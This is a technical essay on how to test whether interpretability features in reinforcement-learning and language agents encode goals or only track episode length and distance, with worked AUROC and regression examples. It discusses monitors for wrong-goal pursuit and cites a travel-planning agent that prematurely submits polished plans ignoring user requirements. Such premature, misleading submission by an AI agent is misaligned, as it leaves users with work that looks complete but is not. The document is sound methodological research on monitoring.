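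The location reading fits the evidence better. The mouse sometimes ignores the edited spot, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese, so a strong signal in channel 55 does not determine where the mouse goes. In a further experiment that supports this reading, the researchers recorded the network's activations at the start of a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference as the mouse moved. The mouse then usually behaved as if it couldn't see the cheese, but adding the difference did not make it pursue the cheese more strongly. The same subtraction worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original spot. Channel 55 therefore supplies the location of something the mouse may pursue, and the rest of the network helps determine whether it does.

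### Channel 121 and the direction of the path

A separate analysis of the same network examined the last convolutional layer, closer to the output. The researcher compared two mazes that differed by one wall, which changed the first move toward the cheese from up to right. The summed activation of channel 121 was high when the path to the cheese led up and low otherwise, and this pattern held across random mazes with cheese in the training region.

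When the cheese was elsewhere, the pattern no longer held. At forks where channel 121's sum was above 30, the mouse went up about 95% of the time but usually missed the cheese. The result was similar for channel 73 and moves to the right. When that channel's sum was high, the path to the right led to the cheese in 33% of the mazes and to the corner in 65%, and the mouse took it in both cases.

These channels are therefore better described as signals to move up or right than as signals about cheese. The researcher tested this for channel 121 by setting it to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse starts at the bottom left, so going up rarely helps. The mouse's success rate rose from 40% to 52%, as expected if the channel had been pushing it upward. In the training mazes, moving up and approaching the cheese often coincided, so a probe trained there could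 have made channel 121 look like a cheese-seeking feature.

Distance also confounds the comparison between training mazes and new ones. In mazes with the cheese in its training region, the forks are closer on average to both the cheese and the corner. The researcher, who did not control for this, said that readers should discount some of the difference because of it. Closer forks could make the channel a more reliable guide to the cheese even if the network treated both kinds of maze the same way.

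The researcher tentatively suggested that many channels each contribute to a move, some toward the cheese and some toward the corner, and that the last layers add up these contributions. If that is right, the mouse's choice of goal may depend on which total is larger, with no single feature encoding it.

### Plans in the Sokoban agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans rather than objects inside an agent that plays Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 board, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable. The agent had no built-in model of the game. Its recurrent memory had three layers, each holding 32 numbers for every square of the board, and the agent updated this memory three times before each move.

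The researchers gave every square two labels: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either label could also be "never". They took the labels from the agent's actions in the rest of the episode, then trained linear probes to predict them from the 32 numbers at a square. These probes did far better than probes given the raw board, so the network had already computed much of the answer.

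Elapsed time could explain only part of this. Late in an episode, the agent will never return to most squares, so a step count helps to predict "never", but it cannot predict which way a box will leave a particular square. The researchers also scored the probes with a measure that weights all five labels equally, on which always predicting "never" would score at most 0.2 out of 1. The confound would return if someone reduced the decoded plan to a single number, such as the number of planned squares left to visit, because that number would shrink as the agent approached the solution, like a distance to the goal.

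The probes' accuracy also depended on time. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra memory updates. Over those steps, the decoded plans became better predictions of what the agent later did, although nothing on the board had changed. Early and late probe readings can therefore differ in accuracy even when the agent has the same goal and is the same distance from it.

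To test whether the agent used the plans, the researchers built levels with a short solution and a long one. They added the probe's "never" direction to the agent's memory at squares on the short route, and at the starting square of the long route they added the direction for its first move. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level the long way. As a control, they repeated the interventions with random directions of similar size.

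| Layer | Agent takes the long route: probe / random | Box takes the long route: probe / random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% / 33.7% | 56.2% / 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% / 29.8% | 72.7% / 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% / 27.8% | 80.6% / 4.1% |

The probe directions did better than the random directions in every comparison, although the random directions gave erratic results, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. The agent uses these features for something more specific than urgency or value, since the edits made it follow a particular longer route. But both the long and short routes ended with all the boxes on targets. The features specify how the agent will reach its goal, and the experiment did not change the goal itself. The closest thing to a choice of goal is the choice of target for each box, and in some episodes the decoded plan switched a box from one target to another.

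Bush and colleagues also compared 50 saved versions of the network, one for each million steps of early training. Versions with more accurate probes also gained more from extra thinking time, which they take as evidence that the agent plans with these features. But both probe accuracy and the benefit of extra thinking time could rise simply because the network had trained for longer, so the interventions are better evidence.

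Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a Sokoban agent with a different architecture. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes the planning mechanism in a recurrent Sokoban network. Other researchers have since tried to retarget agents in the games Heist and Craftax, and have looked for similar features in a language model that moves through a grid.

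### Does a network have to encode its goal?

Some philosophers doubt that there is a goal feature to find. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goals are "multiply realizable", meaning that different networks can pursue the same goal through quite different internal arrangements, and one network may contain several such arrangements. A probe that detects one arrangement may therefore miss another.

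To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks. They then trained a separate classifier to identify the task each network had learned from its raw weights. Linear and non-linear versions of this classifier both performed at chance once there were enough networks for a reliable result. They conclude that "Goals are not directly encoded", but accept that the classifier's limits could also explain the failure.

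The experiment is not evidence against a feature such as channel 55. It tested whether a goal looks the same in the weights of different networks, whereas a feature is a quantity in the activations of one network. Two networks can compute the same thing with their units in a different order, so their lists of weights can differ even when their behaviour is the same. Mini and colleagues' claim requires channel 55 to track cheese only in the network they studied, and a monitor fitted to one agent has to work only on that agent. The experiment also used classification tasks, in which the networks took no actions and had no outcome to pursue over time.

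The objection is stronger when one network contains several such arrangements. The maze agent has at least 11 channels that track the cheese, plus other cheese-tracking mechanisms that nobody has located. A monitor that reads only channel 55 could miss a mouse that is using another channel or mechanism to head for the cheese, so a low reading would not show that the mouse has a different goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that part of a goal may lie outside the agent. They imagine a mouse that finds cheese by searching for something yellow, with nothing inside it that represents cheese as such. An experiment by Langosco and colleagues resembles this case. They trained a mouse to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of the 102 trials where it could reach the gem without passing through the line. In the training mazes, a feature for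 "yellow" and a feature for "the line" would have been indistinguishable.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows more such comparisons. It trains agents in 8 × 8 mazes where the goal can be any of 12 combinations of colour and shape, sometimes with a second object that earns nothing. Varying the goal object does not remove the effect of distance on return. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 on every other step, so whichever object is the goal, the best undiscounted return from d steps away is 1 − 0.1(d − 1).

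The objection most relevant to time and progress comes from biology. Rajcic and Søgaard cite work by El-Gaby and colleagues, who found that mice learning a task encode their progress toward a goal at each step of behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to mean that the animals need no explicit representation of the goal to reach it. If an artificial agent worked the same way, its progress signal could guide its behaviour without encoding a goal.

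## Comparing episodes of equal length

A progress signal or a step count can separate correct from wrong-goal episodes because one group lasts longer. If that is the only reason, the separation should disappear among episodes of equal length. The published examples of this control come from robot policies and language agents, and no study seems to have applied it yet to the sparse features of a game-playing agent. These examples also label episodes by success or failure rather than by goal. Length can correlate with both kinds of label in the same way, because an agent that pursues the wrong goal often misses the event that would have ended the episode early.

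### How length leaks into a score

Suppose an episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese, or after 40 steps if it never does. Every mouse that heads for the cheese reaches it at step 10, while every mouse that heads for the corner goes there and stays until step 40. To look for a sign of the wrong goal, a researcher scores each episode by a feature's highest value, then computes the AUROC with the corner episodes as positives.

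A pure step counter peaks at 40 in every corner-bound episode and at 10 in every cheese-bound one, so its AUROC is 1.0. Even random noise has an AUROC of 0.8. If every reading is an independent draw from the same distribution, one episode of each kind gives 50 readings, each equally likely to be the highest. Forty of them come from the corner-bound episode, so it has the higher maximum with probability 40/50 = 0.8.

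At step 10, all the episodes are still available for comparison. The counter reads 10 in every one, and since AUROC counts a tie as half a win, it scores 0.5. The noise also scores 0.5, because a single draw is as likely to be higher in one episode as in the other. Other ways of scoring an episode leak length to different degrees (the 0.5 for average noise assumes a symmetric distribution):

| Score given to each episode | Step counter | Random noise |
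|---|---|---|
| Highest reading | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Lowest reading | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Average reading | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Last reading | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Reading at step 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In practice, failed episodes often run long. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) tests language agents that call software tools under fixed budgets. Of its 3,725 failed episodes, 91.5% ended at a limit set by the test software, or 78.7% excluding runs that the software stopped as infeasible. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compared three coding agents on two benchmarks and found that failed runs were longer on average in every case, by 12.6% to 82.5%. If every run had the average length for its group, the maximum of pure noise would score about 0.53 at the smallest gap and 0.65 at the largest.

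Failed episodes can also be cut short. When Ahmed and colleagues tested their failure monitor on a physical robot, an operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong. A short episode can then indicate failure, and a step counter would leak the label in the opposite direction.

### Pairing episodes of equal length

The most direct control is a length-matched split. The researcher groups episodes by final length T, reads the feature at the same step t in every episode of a group, and computes an AUROC for how well the feature separates correct from wrong-goal episodes in that group. The final score is the average of these AUROCs, weighted by the number of correct and wrong-goal pairs in each group.

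This test is strict because both mice in a pair match on elapsed time t, on the elapsed fraction t/T and, if neither takes a detour after the reading, on distance to the goal, which is then T − t steps. A feature that still separates the goals must therefore carry information other than these three quantities.

The test requires groups whose lengths overlap. The invented example has no pairs of equal length, because every cheese-bound episode lasts 10 steps and every corner-bound one lasts 40. Wide length bands would create pairs, but length would again partly affect the score. If a band from 10 to 19 steps holds correct episodes of 12 steps and wrong-goal episodes of 18, the maximum of pure noise gives a score of 18/(18 + 12) = 0.6. Final length is also unknown while an episode is running, so a matched score does not directly measure how well a feature would work as a live warning.

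A looser alternative is to compare episodes at the same stage of a task. In *Polished but Unresolved*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked inside a travel-planning language agent for a state in which it prematurely submits a polished plan that ignores the user's requirements. Their probe separated these submissions from sound ones with an AUROC of 0.890. Both groups were final answers, so a probe that detected only the end of the task could not have separated them. The groups still differed in task progress by design, because the premature submissions had a requirement score of at most 0.3 out of 1 and the sound ones had at least 0.85.

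Chen and colleagues also compared the premature submissions with moments when the agent had unresolved requirements but kept working, and the probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.929. This rules out progress as the only explanation. But a linear probe can add two signals, so one that combined "about to submit" with "little completed" would pass both tests.

### Cutting episodes to a shared prefix

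To use every episode, the researcher can cut them all at a step that each one reaches and compute the score from what remains. Bedi (2026) did this in *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, using 80 simulated recordings of a robot arm carrying a bowl to a plate. In 64 of them, the gripper opened too early and dropped the bowl, and the recording ran to the 500-step limit. The 16 clean recordings ended at around step 325. Bedi tested several measures of recording quality on the full recordings, then again on only the first 324 steps.

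| Measure | AUROC, full recording | AUROC, first 324 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the path | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Outlier detector | 1.000 | 0.440 |
| Similarity to the average clean path | 1.000 | 0.638 |
| Distance to the nearest clean recordings | 1.000 | 0.712 |
| Smoothness | 0.979 | 0.447 |
| Time at which the gripper opens | 0.957 | 0.804 |

Although these measures describe movement rather than features of a network, episode length leaks into them in the same way. Four of the six separated the full recordings perfectly, but two of those four fell to chance or below once the recordings were cut to equal length. The measure built to detect this fault held up best. It could do so because the gripper had opened before step 324 in 91% of the faulty recordings, so the cut left most of the evidence in place.

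A prefix is less useful when the evidence of failure comes late. Ahmed and colleagues found this on two simulated tasks where failed episodes ran to the step limit. They scored their monitors only on the opening frames, where length alone gave an AUROC of 0.50. When the robot had to press a bell, failing arms never reached it, and signs of failure were already visible in the opening frames. A monitor built on named sparse-autoencoder units scored 0.72, against 0.63 for one built on the raw activations. When the robot had to lift a pot, most failures came after both arms had grasped it, beyond the opening frames, and the sparse-unit monitor scored 0.58 against 0.60 for raw activations. This is the closest published work to a length-matched test of sparse features. The 0.991 quoted earlier for the same method came from a different benchmark.

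The prefix has to contain the same number of steps in every episode, not the same fraction of each. *Last Step Matters* (2026) compares language-agent runs at every 10% of their final length. If the invented mouse example used that method, the halfway reading would come at step 5 when the mouse is heading for the cheese and at step 20 when it is heading for the corner, so the step counter would score 1.0 again.

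Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, measured this leak by rebuilding a published failure predictor for coding agents. The predictor had an AUROC of 0.630 when applied 25% of the way through each run, and 0.566 when applied after a fixed number of turns, chosen so that it saw about as much of each run. Final length alone gave 0.614, so much of the apparent gain came from knowing how long the run would be, which nobody knows while it is in progress.

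### Comparing the episodes still running

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, used both a fixed prefix and a control that can reach later steps. The paper is mainly about how robot policies respond to reworded instructions, but an appendix tests four signals that might warn of failure. The policy, OpenVLA-OFT, plans eight actions, executes them and then plans again. For three of the signals, the researchers measured how much the planned actions changed at each replanning step when they reworded the instruction, altered the camera image, or added noise to the network's activations. The fourth signal, temporal consistency, compares each new plan with the robot's previous actions. None of these measurements affected what the robot did.

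On the standard version of the tasks, successful episodes took a median of 13 replanning steps and failed ones took 28. The number of replanning steps alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 1.000. Each signal's score for a whole episode was the maximum of its running average. The researchers then rescored the same episodes using only the first five replanning steps, which every episode reached. They also ran a harder version of the tasks, with an extra mug in the scene.

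| Signal | Standard tasks, whole episode | Standard tasks, first five steps | Harder tasks, first five steps (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded instruction | 0.836 | 0.480 | 0.600 (0.512–0.683) |
| Altered image | 0.959 | 0.444 | 0.512 (0.436–0.590) |
| Noise in activations | 1.000 | 0.539 | 0.509 (0.428–0.589) |
| Temporal consistency | 1.000 | 0.629 | 0.524 (0.430–0.622) |

We cannot tell from the whole-episode scores or the low prefix scores on the standard tasks whether the signals detect failure. The prefix scores are inconclusive because only 14 of the 500 episodes failed. All four intervals included 0.5, which Li and colleagues describe as a lack of statistical power. Over whole episodes, the maximum of pure noise would have scored only about 28/(28 + 13) = 0.68 at these lengths, so the signals must also have changed systematically during the episodes. They may have drifted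 with time, or the robot may have become less consistent when it was in trouble. A whole-episode score cannot distinguish these explanations.

The harder tasks gave 51 failures in 500 episodes, enough for a more informative test. The number of replanning steps still predicted failure almost perfectly, at 0.999. Over the first five steps, only the response to reworded instructions predicted failure better than chance. But the three signals based on altered inputs or activations all had medians about 1.5 times higher in failed episodes than in successful ones. Those medians pool every replanning step, and failed episodes averaged 28 steps, while successful ones averaged 13. More than half of the steps in failed episodes therefore came after a typical successful episode had ended.

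To test for later warning signs, the researchers borrowed the risk set from survival analysis. At each step t, they kept only the episodes that were still running, scored each one using its signal up to t, and computed the AUROC for predicting how it would end. Because all the episodes in a risk set have lasted t steps, a step counter gets an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level. An operator watching a live robot must also predict the outcome knowing how long the episode has lasted but not when it will end.

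From step 1 to step 7, the response to reworded instructions had an AUROC between 0.598 and 0.620, and the other signals were at chance. The others became informative from about step 8, and by about step 12 noise in the activations and temporal consistency had overtaken the response to reworded instructions, with AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.79. Li and colleagues call 0.60 a small early signal. They did not correct its intervals for the 28 comparisons (four signals at seven steps), and the result covers one policy and one change to the scene.

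The late results cover only the 85 to 175 episodes that were still running. If these included all 51 failures, only 34 to 124 were successes. Those successes were slow, and in some of them the agent may have recovered from mistakes. The late AUROCs therefore measure how well a signal separates failures from slow successes, which could be harder or easier than separating failures from successes in general.

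Because runs drop out at every step, AUROC may rise because the group has changed, not because the signal is stronger. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues checked for this by following a fixed group of 63,657 coding runs that reached at least ten turns. Their predictor's AUROC for runs of the same task still rose, from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so runs dropping out did not explain the rise. This check works only on recorded data because it requires knowing in advance which runs will last.

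### A time-only baseline

A researcher can also leave episode lengths unequal and require the feature to predict better than length alone. The researcher fits a baseline predictor that receives only the step count, or the episode length if the feature's score also uses whole episodes. The baseline and the feature-based predictor use the same training and test episodes, and the researcher reports an uncertainty interval for the difference in AUROC.

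A feature that does no better than this baseline may still carry information beyond time, but the comparison has not shown that it does. A better test is whether adding the feature to the time-only predictor improves its predictions. Beating the baseline does not show that a feature represents the goal, since a feature that tracks distance could also beat a step counter. Telling the two apart requires a regression on distance with elapsed time held fixed.

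As a baseline, Ahmed and colleagues used an alarm that sounded once an attempt had lasted longer than 95% of the successful ones, which happened 49 to 158 steps after the failure began. The monitor based on named features responded within 10 to 28 steps. This was too early for elapsed time alone to explain its warnings, though they could still have reflected a lack of progress.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained linear probes on the internal activations of two open language models to predict failure on coding tasks, and compared the probes with a baseline that used only length. Each model had attempted the same 500 tasks ten times. The researchers cut the runs after one, three, five and ten turns and took the activations at the last token from four layers. The baseline used that token's position, the logarithm of the position, and the number of turns. On one of the models, Laguna-XS.2,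 the baseline had a higher AUROC than the best probe at all four points, by 0.071, 0.093, 0.055 and 0.029.

All the runs had taken the same number of turns at each cut, so the useful input must have been the token position. This varies with how much text a run has processed, so runs with equal numbers of turns can still differ in length, and a transformer can detect the difference. The probes recovered run length from the activations with an R² of up to 0.98.

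### Hard tasks and failing runs

The length baseline succeeded by distinguishing between tasks, which differ in how much text they involve and how often runs fail. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared failed and successful runs only within the same task and model, the baseline's AUROC fell to between 0.502 and 0.503.

They illustrate the problem with two tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that never looks at a run and only gives each task its failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, has an AUROC of 0.9 over all 20 runs. Of the 100 pairs of one failed and one successful run, it ranks 81 correctly, ties on 18 and gets one wrong. The 18 ties are the pairs from the same task, so within either task the AUROC is 0.5. In general,

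A(pooled) = w·A(within) + (1 − w)·A(cross)

where w is the share of pairs that come from the same task and model, A(within) is the AUROC over those pairs, and A(cross) is the AUROC over the rest. Here w is 0.18. With more tasks it becomes tiny: for Laguna-XS.2's runs it was about 0.0007. The pooled score then measures almost nothing except how well a predictor tells tasks apart. In a separate collection of 80,036 coding runs, a predictor that knew only how often each model failed each task scored 0.945 overall and 0.500 within tasks.

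The hidden-state probes did little better than chance within tasks, with mean AUROCs of 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2 and 0.509 for the other model. The same method detected a planted feature that encoded the outcome, with an AUROC of 1.000. For Laguna-XS.2, the data were enough to rule out an AUROC of about 0.554 or more, but not a weaker signal such as 0.53. To save memory, the researchers excluded runs longer than 16,000 tokens. This selected runs by their final length, so the finding applies to early activations in the shorter runs.

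For the mouse, each maze is a task. A feature that only detects large mazes could score well if the mouse tends to go to the corner in those mazes. A researcher can remove this effect by running the mouse several times in each maze, sampling its actions from its policy, and comparing only runs in the same maze. This keeps the layout and the initial distance to each destination fixed. The robot-policy baseline described earlier, built from the task pair and the time, also scored much lower within a single pair.

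### When the goal causes the length

An agent's goal often helps determine how long an episode lasts. If the corner is further away than the cheese, a mouse going to the corner takes longer. Matching episodes on final length then selects them by a consequence of the goal the researcher wants to detect, which can create a new confound.

Suppose the cheese is 10 steps from the start and the corner is 40, and each episode ends when the mouse reaches its destination. Of 100 cheese-bound mice, 95 go straight there, and the other five get lost in dead ends and take 40 steps. All 100 corner-bound mice go straight to the corner in 40 steps. A length-matched split discards the 95 direct cheese-bound episodes and compares five mice that got lost with 100 that didn't.

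Suppose a feature switches on when a mouse has been lost, whatever its destination. Across all 200 episodes, its AUROC for picking out cheese-bound mice is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525, barely above chance. In the matched episodes, it is on for all five cheese-bound mice and off for every corner-bound one, so its AUROC is 1.0. Matching therefore removes the step counter but makes a detector of lost mice look like a perfect cheese feature.

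Matching episodes by length can also discard a goal signal. A different mouse might be trained to inspect some number of corridors before leaving the maze, and have a feature that encodes that number. If the mouse relies on this feature, the feature represents a goal, but it also largely determines how long the episode lasts. The feature would therefore hardly vary among episodes of equal length, and its AUROC would fall toward 0.5.

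The best remedy is usually to read the feature at the same step in every episode instead of matching episodes on final length. The goal influences when an episode ends, but the researcher chooses when to read the feature. At step 5 in the lost-mice example, all 200 mice are still running, so the comparison includes the ordinary ones. A step counter scores 0.5 there, while the corridor feature could still separate its mice. An early reading fails only if the signal has not appeared yet. For example, if the mouse settles on a destination at a fork at step 15, even a perfect goal feature may score 0.5 at step 5.

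For later readings, the risk set is the better choice, but researchers should report how many episodes of each kind remain and how they differ from those that have ended. In the mouse example, comparing the number of dead ends visited would reveal the problem. Researchers should also report the uncontrolled score alongside the controlled one, because the gap shows how much the result depends on length. Researchers who control the environment can avoid much of the problem by using mazes where the cheese and the corner are equally far away.

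A feature with a high controlled score cannot be only a step counter, because it separates goals at the same step. A low score is harder to interpret. The feature may have tracked time all along, or the control may have removed the part of the goal that affects episode length.

### The cost in statistical power

Every control that discards episodes makes a real signal harder to detect. For a feature unrelated to the label, the standard deviation of the AUROC across repeated samples is

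σ = √[(P + N + 1) / (12PN)]

where P and N are the numbers of positive and negative episodes. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues use a version of this formula summed over tasks. They also give a rule for the smallest AUROC that a study has an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance level, which is 0.5 + 2.8σ. The table applies the formula and the rule to the samples above. Except for the group sizes, the figures are new calculations and only approximate.

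| Comparison | Episodes in each group | σ | Smallest detectable AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse example, all episodes | 100 and 100 | 0.041 | 0.61 |
| Mouse example, matched on length | 5 and 100 | 0.133 | 0.87 |
| Bedi, robot recordings | 16 and 64 | 0.081 | 0.73 |
| Li and colleagues, standard tasks | 14 and 486 | 0.078 | 0.72 |
| Li and colleagues, harder tasks | 51 and 449 | 0.043 | 0.62 |

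A score's reliability depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. The standard robot tasks had 486 successes but only 14 failures, so the 0.629 for temporal consistency could easily be chance. The same applies to the 0.638 in Bedi's study for similarity to the average clean path.

Comparisons within a maze lose data in another way, because a maze is useful only if the mouse goes to each destination at least once across its attempts. If the mouse goes to the cheese with probability q, then r attempts include both outcomes with probability 1 − qʳ − (1 − q)ʳ. For q = 0.9, this is 27% with three attempts and 65% with ten. In the coding study, Laguna-XS.2 produced both outcomes on 203 of the 500 tasks, and 142 of those remained after the limit on run length.

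A researcher can plan for these losses by recording extra episodes. Detecting an AUROC of 0.6 takes about 130 episodes in each group after matching. In the mouse example, only one cheese-bound episode in twenty has a match, so the researcher would need to record about 2,600 cheese-bound episodes.

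## Measuring a feature against distance to the goal

A feature that separates mice heading for the cheese from mice heading for the corner at the same step does more than count steps, but it may only track how far each mouse still has to go. A distance-to-goal analysis checks for this by comparing readings from the same elapsed time t at different remaining distances d, then readings from the same distance at different times.

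### Plotting the feature in bands

The analysis needs a distance to the goal for every step of every episode. In a maze, breadth-first search can provide it by labelling the goal square 0, the open squares next to it 1, their unlabelled neighbours 2, and so on until every reachable square has a number. Each number is the length of the shortest path to the goal, so one search covers every position the mouse visits in that maze. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) computes distances this way, from the maze layout, not from recorded runs. It then scores a goal representation by Spearman's rank correlation between the distances decoded from it and the true ones. This compares only the order of the two sets of distances, so a feature can score well even if its relationship to distance is nonlinear.

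Each step now has a feature reading, an elapsed time and a distance. The researcher groups the readings into narrow bands of time, such as steps 10 to 12, and plots the feature against distance within each band. The researcher then regroups the readings by distance and plots the feature against time. In a wide band, time and distance could still vary together. If every episode lasts 40 steps, for example, distance falls from 30 to 21 between steps 10 and 19, so a feature that only counts steps would appear to track distance within that band.

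### What different features would show

The table gives the expected plots for mice that take no detours, so that an episode lasts T = t + d steps.

| What the feature tracks | Against distance, at a fixed time | Against time, at a fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time, t | Flat | Rises |
| Distance to the destination, d | Rises | Flat |
| Value, γ^d | Falls along a curve | Flat |
| Elapsed fraction, t/T | Falls | Rises |
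| Length of the whole route, T | Rises | Rises |
| Which goal the mouse is pursuing | Flat | Flat |

The elapsed fraction changes in both plots because it equals t/(t + d), where t is the number of steps walked and d is the number left. A mouse that has walked 10 steps and has 10 left is at 0.5. With 30 steps left it would be at 0.25, and with 30 steps walked and 10 left it would be at 0.75.

A feature that detects large mazes is easy to mistake for one that tracks distance to the goal. At any given step, mice in larger mazes tend to have further to go, so the maze-size detector's reading rises with distance. Plotting readings against elapsed time at a fixed distance distinguishes the two. Among mice 10 steps from their destination, those that have walked longest are in the largest mazes, so the detector's reading rises with time while a distance feature's reading stays flat.

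A feature that encodes only the destination is flat in both plots if each plot covers mice with the same destination. If the researcher pools all the mice and the corner is usually further away than the cheese, most of the long distances belong to mice heading for the corner, so the same feature appears to vary with distance. The researcher should therefore plot each destination separately before concluding that a feature tracks distance.

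### Partial R²

Plots show the shape of a relationship, and a regression measures its strength. The researcher predicts the feature f from both quantities,

f ≈ b₀ + b₁t + b₂d

and compares the errors with those of a regression on time alone. Write E(time) for the sum of squared errors with time alone and E(both) for the sum with time and distance. The partial R² for distance is the share of the variation left over by time that distance accounts for:

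partial R² = [E(time) − E(both)] / E(time) = [R²(both) − R²(time)] / [1 − R²(time)]

Here is a small invented case, with four readings from direct routes of 15, 25, 25 and 35 steps.

| t | d | Feature | Predicted from time | Predicted from time and distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 20 | 4 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| 15 | 10 | 10 | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| 15 | 20 | 7 | 8.5 | 6.5 |

In a regression on time alone, the squared errors add up to 17. Adding distance reduces them to 1, so the partial R² for distance is 16/17, or 0.94. In a regression on distance alone, they add up to 5, and adding time reduces them to 1, so the partial R² for time is 4/5, or 0.80. This is much higher than time's ordinary R² of 0.19 because distance leaves so little variation to explain. Researchers should report both kinds of R², since a large partial R² can describe a very small effect.

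Partial R² is most useful when time and distance are correlated. If episode lengths have a standard deviation of a quarter of their mean, the correlation between time and distance is −0.70. A perfect step counter then has an R² of 0.49 with distance alone, which could be mistaken for evidence that it tracks distance, but its partial R² for distance is zero.

A regression with three coefficients can fit four readings closely by chance, so the researcher should fit it on some episodes and compute the errors on others. Each episode must fall entirely on one side of the split, because neighbouring steps of an episode are nearly identical. On held-out episodes, the partial R² can be negative, which means that adding distance made the predictions worse. A straight line also fits γ^d imperfectly, and the time term may account for some of what the line misses. Taking the logarithm of a suspected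 value feature solves this, as does fitting a separate average for each band of distance.

### When time and distance move together

If every episode lasts exactly 40 steps and the mouse takes no detours, the formulas d, 40 − t and 20 + d/2 − t/2 all give the same predictions, so the regression has no unique solution. If the episode lengths vary slightly, the solution is unique, but a little noise can change its coefficients a lot.

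The coefficient on distance depends only on the part of d that t cannot predict. If r is the correlation between t and d, that part has a share 1 − r² of the variance of d. The coefficient's standard error is therefore larger than it would be with uncorrelated predictors by a factor of

1/√(1 − r²)

This factor is 1.4 when r is −0.70, 3.2 when r is −0.95 and 7.1 when r is −0.99. By the earlier formula, r takes these values when the standard deviation of episode length is 25%, 9% and 4% of the mean, respectively. Skilled agents in similar mazes could easily produce episode lengths that uniform.

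When step number and distance to the goal are too closely correlated to separate, the regression often produces two large coefficients whose effects partly cancel, or coefficients that change sign when the researcher drops a few episodes. The predictions can still be accurate, so a high R² does not rule out the problem. To see how much the coefficients vary, the researcher can resample whole episodes and refit the regression each time. Resampling single steps would make the coefficients look too stable, because steps from the same episode are not independent. On direct routes, mice at the same step differ in distance only because their episodes differ in length, and 1,000 readings from 20 episodes contain at most 20 different lengths.

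### Distance to the cheese and distance to the corner

Passing all these checks does not make a feature a goal representation, because the distance it follows could be to the cheese or to the corner. In the original training mazes the cheese is in the corner, so the two distances are the same. Once a researcher moves the cheese, searching the maze from each location gives two distances for every square, and both can go into the regression along with time.

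If the feature follows the distance to the cheese even in episodes where the mouse walks to the corner, it encodes where the cheese is relative to the mouse, much as channel 55 encodes the cheese's location. It doesn't indicate whether the cheese is the mouse's goal. Mini and colleagues found that distance to the cheese still helps to predict the mouse's choice at the forks, so such a feature could beat a simple baseline even if it doesn't encode a goal.

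Alternatively, the feature may follow the distance to whichever place the mouse is heading for, as value does when both destinations seem equally rewarding to the agent. The feature alone does not identify the destination, but an observer with a map may be able to infer it. If the reading corresponds to 12 remaining steps, and the cheese is 12 steps away and the corner 30, the mouse is probably going to the cheese. This inference fails wherever the two distances are equal.

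A feature that tracks the distance to the corner in every episode suggests that some part of the network assigns value to the corner. But in CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the critic had learned a location as its proxy, while the actor had learned a direction. A corner-distance feature in the critic may therefore not show what guides the mouse's movements.

A feature supports a claim about the goal itself only if its value differs between mice heading for the cheese and mice heading for the corner when elapsed time and the distances to both places are the same. With a memoryless agent, the matched readings have to come from different mazes, because the same position in the same maze produces the same image, and so the same activations, whichever way the mouse then goes.

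### Choosing the distance

A mouse may be one square from the cheese in a straight line but 20 steps away by the shortest path if a wall separates them. In an open room, the two distances rank most positions in a similar order, so a feature that correlates with one will seem to correlate with the other.

In *ChronoSRL*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) trained a critic for a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, that walks through mazes. The critic represents the ant's situation and its goal as points in an abstract space. One term in the training objective pushed the distance between the points to match the time the ant took to reach the goal. Another pushed the distance to at least 1,000 steps for goals the ant had not reached. After training, they started the ant from each free cell of a maze, let it walk to a fixed goal, and compared the critic's distance with the number of steps the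 ant still needed.

In one maze, the rank correlation between the critic's distance and the remaining steps was 0.93. Straight-line distance was also strongly related to the remaining steps there, so this result does not show that the critic measures travel time. For another maze, where the goal lay behind a wall, Bohlinger and Peters computed a partial rank correlation, which removes the part of the relationship that straight-line distance explains. The critic's distance still had a correlation of 0.62 with the remaining steps and hardly depended on straight-line distance. When the critic was trained without the two extra terms, its distance depended about equally on the remaining steps and straight-line distance. When the researchers removed only the term for unreached goals, the critic's distance followed straight-line distance instead.

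The researchers did not also hold elapsed time fixed. The feature is still unlikely to be a step count, because the critic has no memory and the ant started from every cell, so it passed the same places at many different times. But they had trained the critic to encode travel time, and the maps used one goal per maze. The result demonstrates a way to tell two distances apart, but it is not evidence that such a feature arises without that training or that it identifies a goal.

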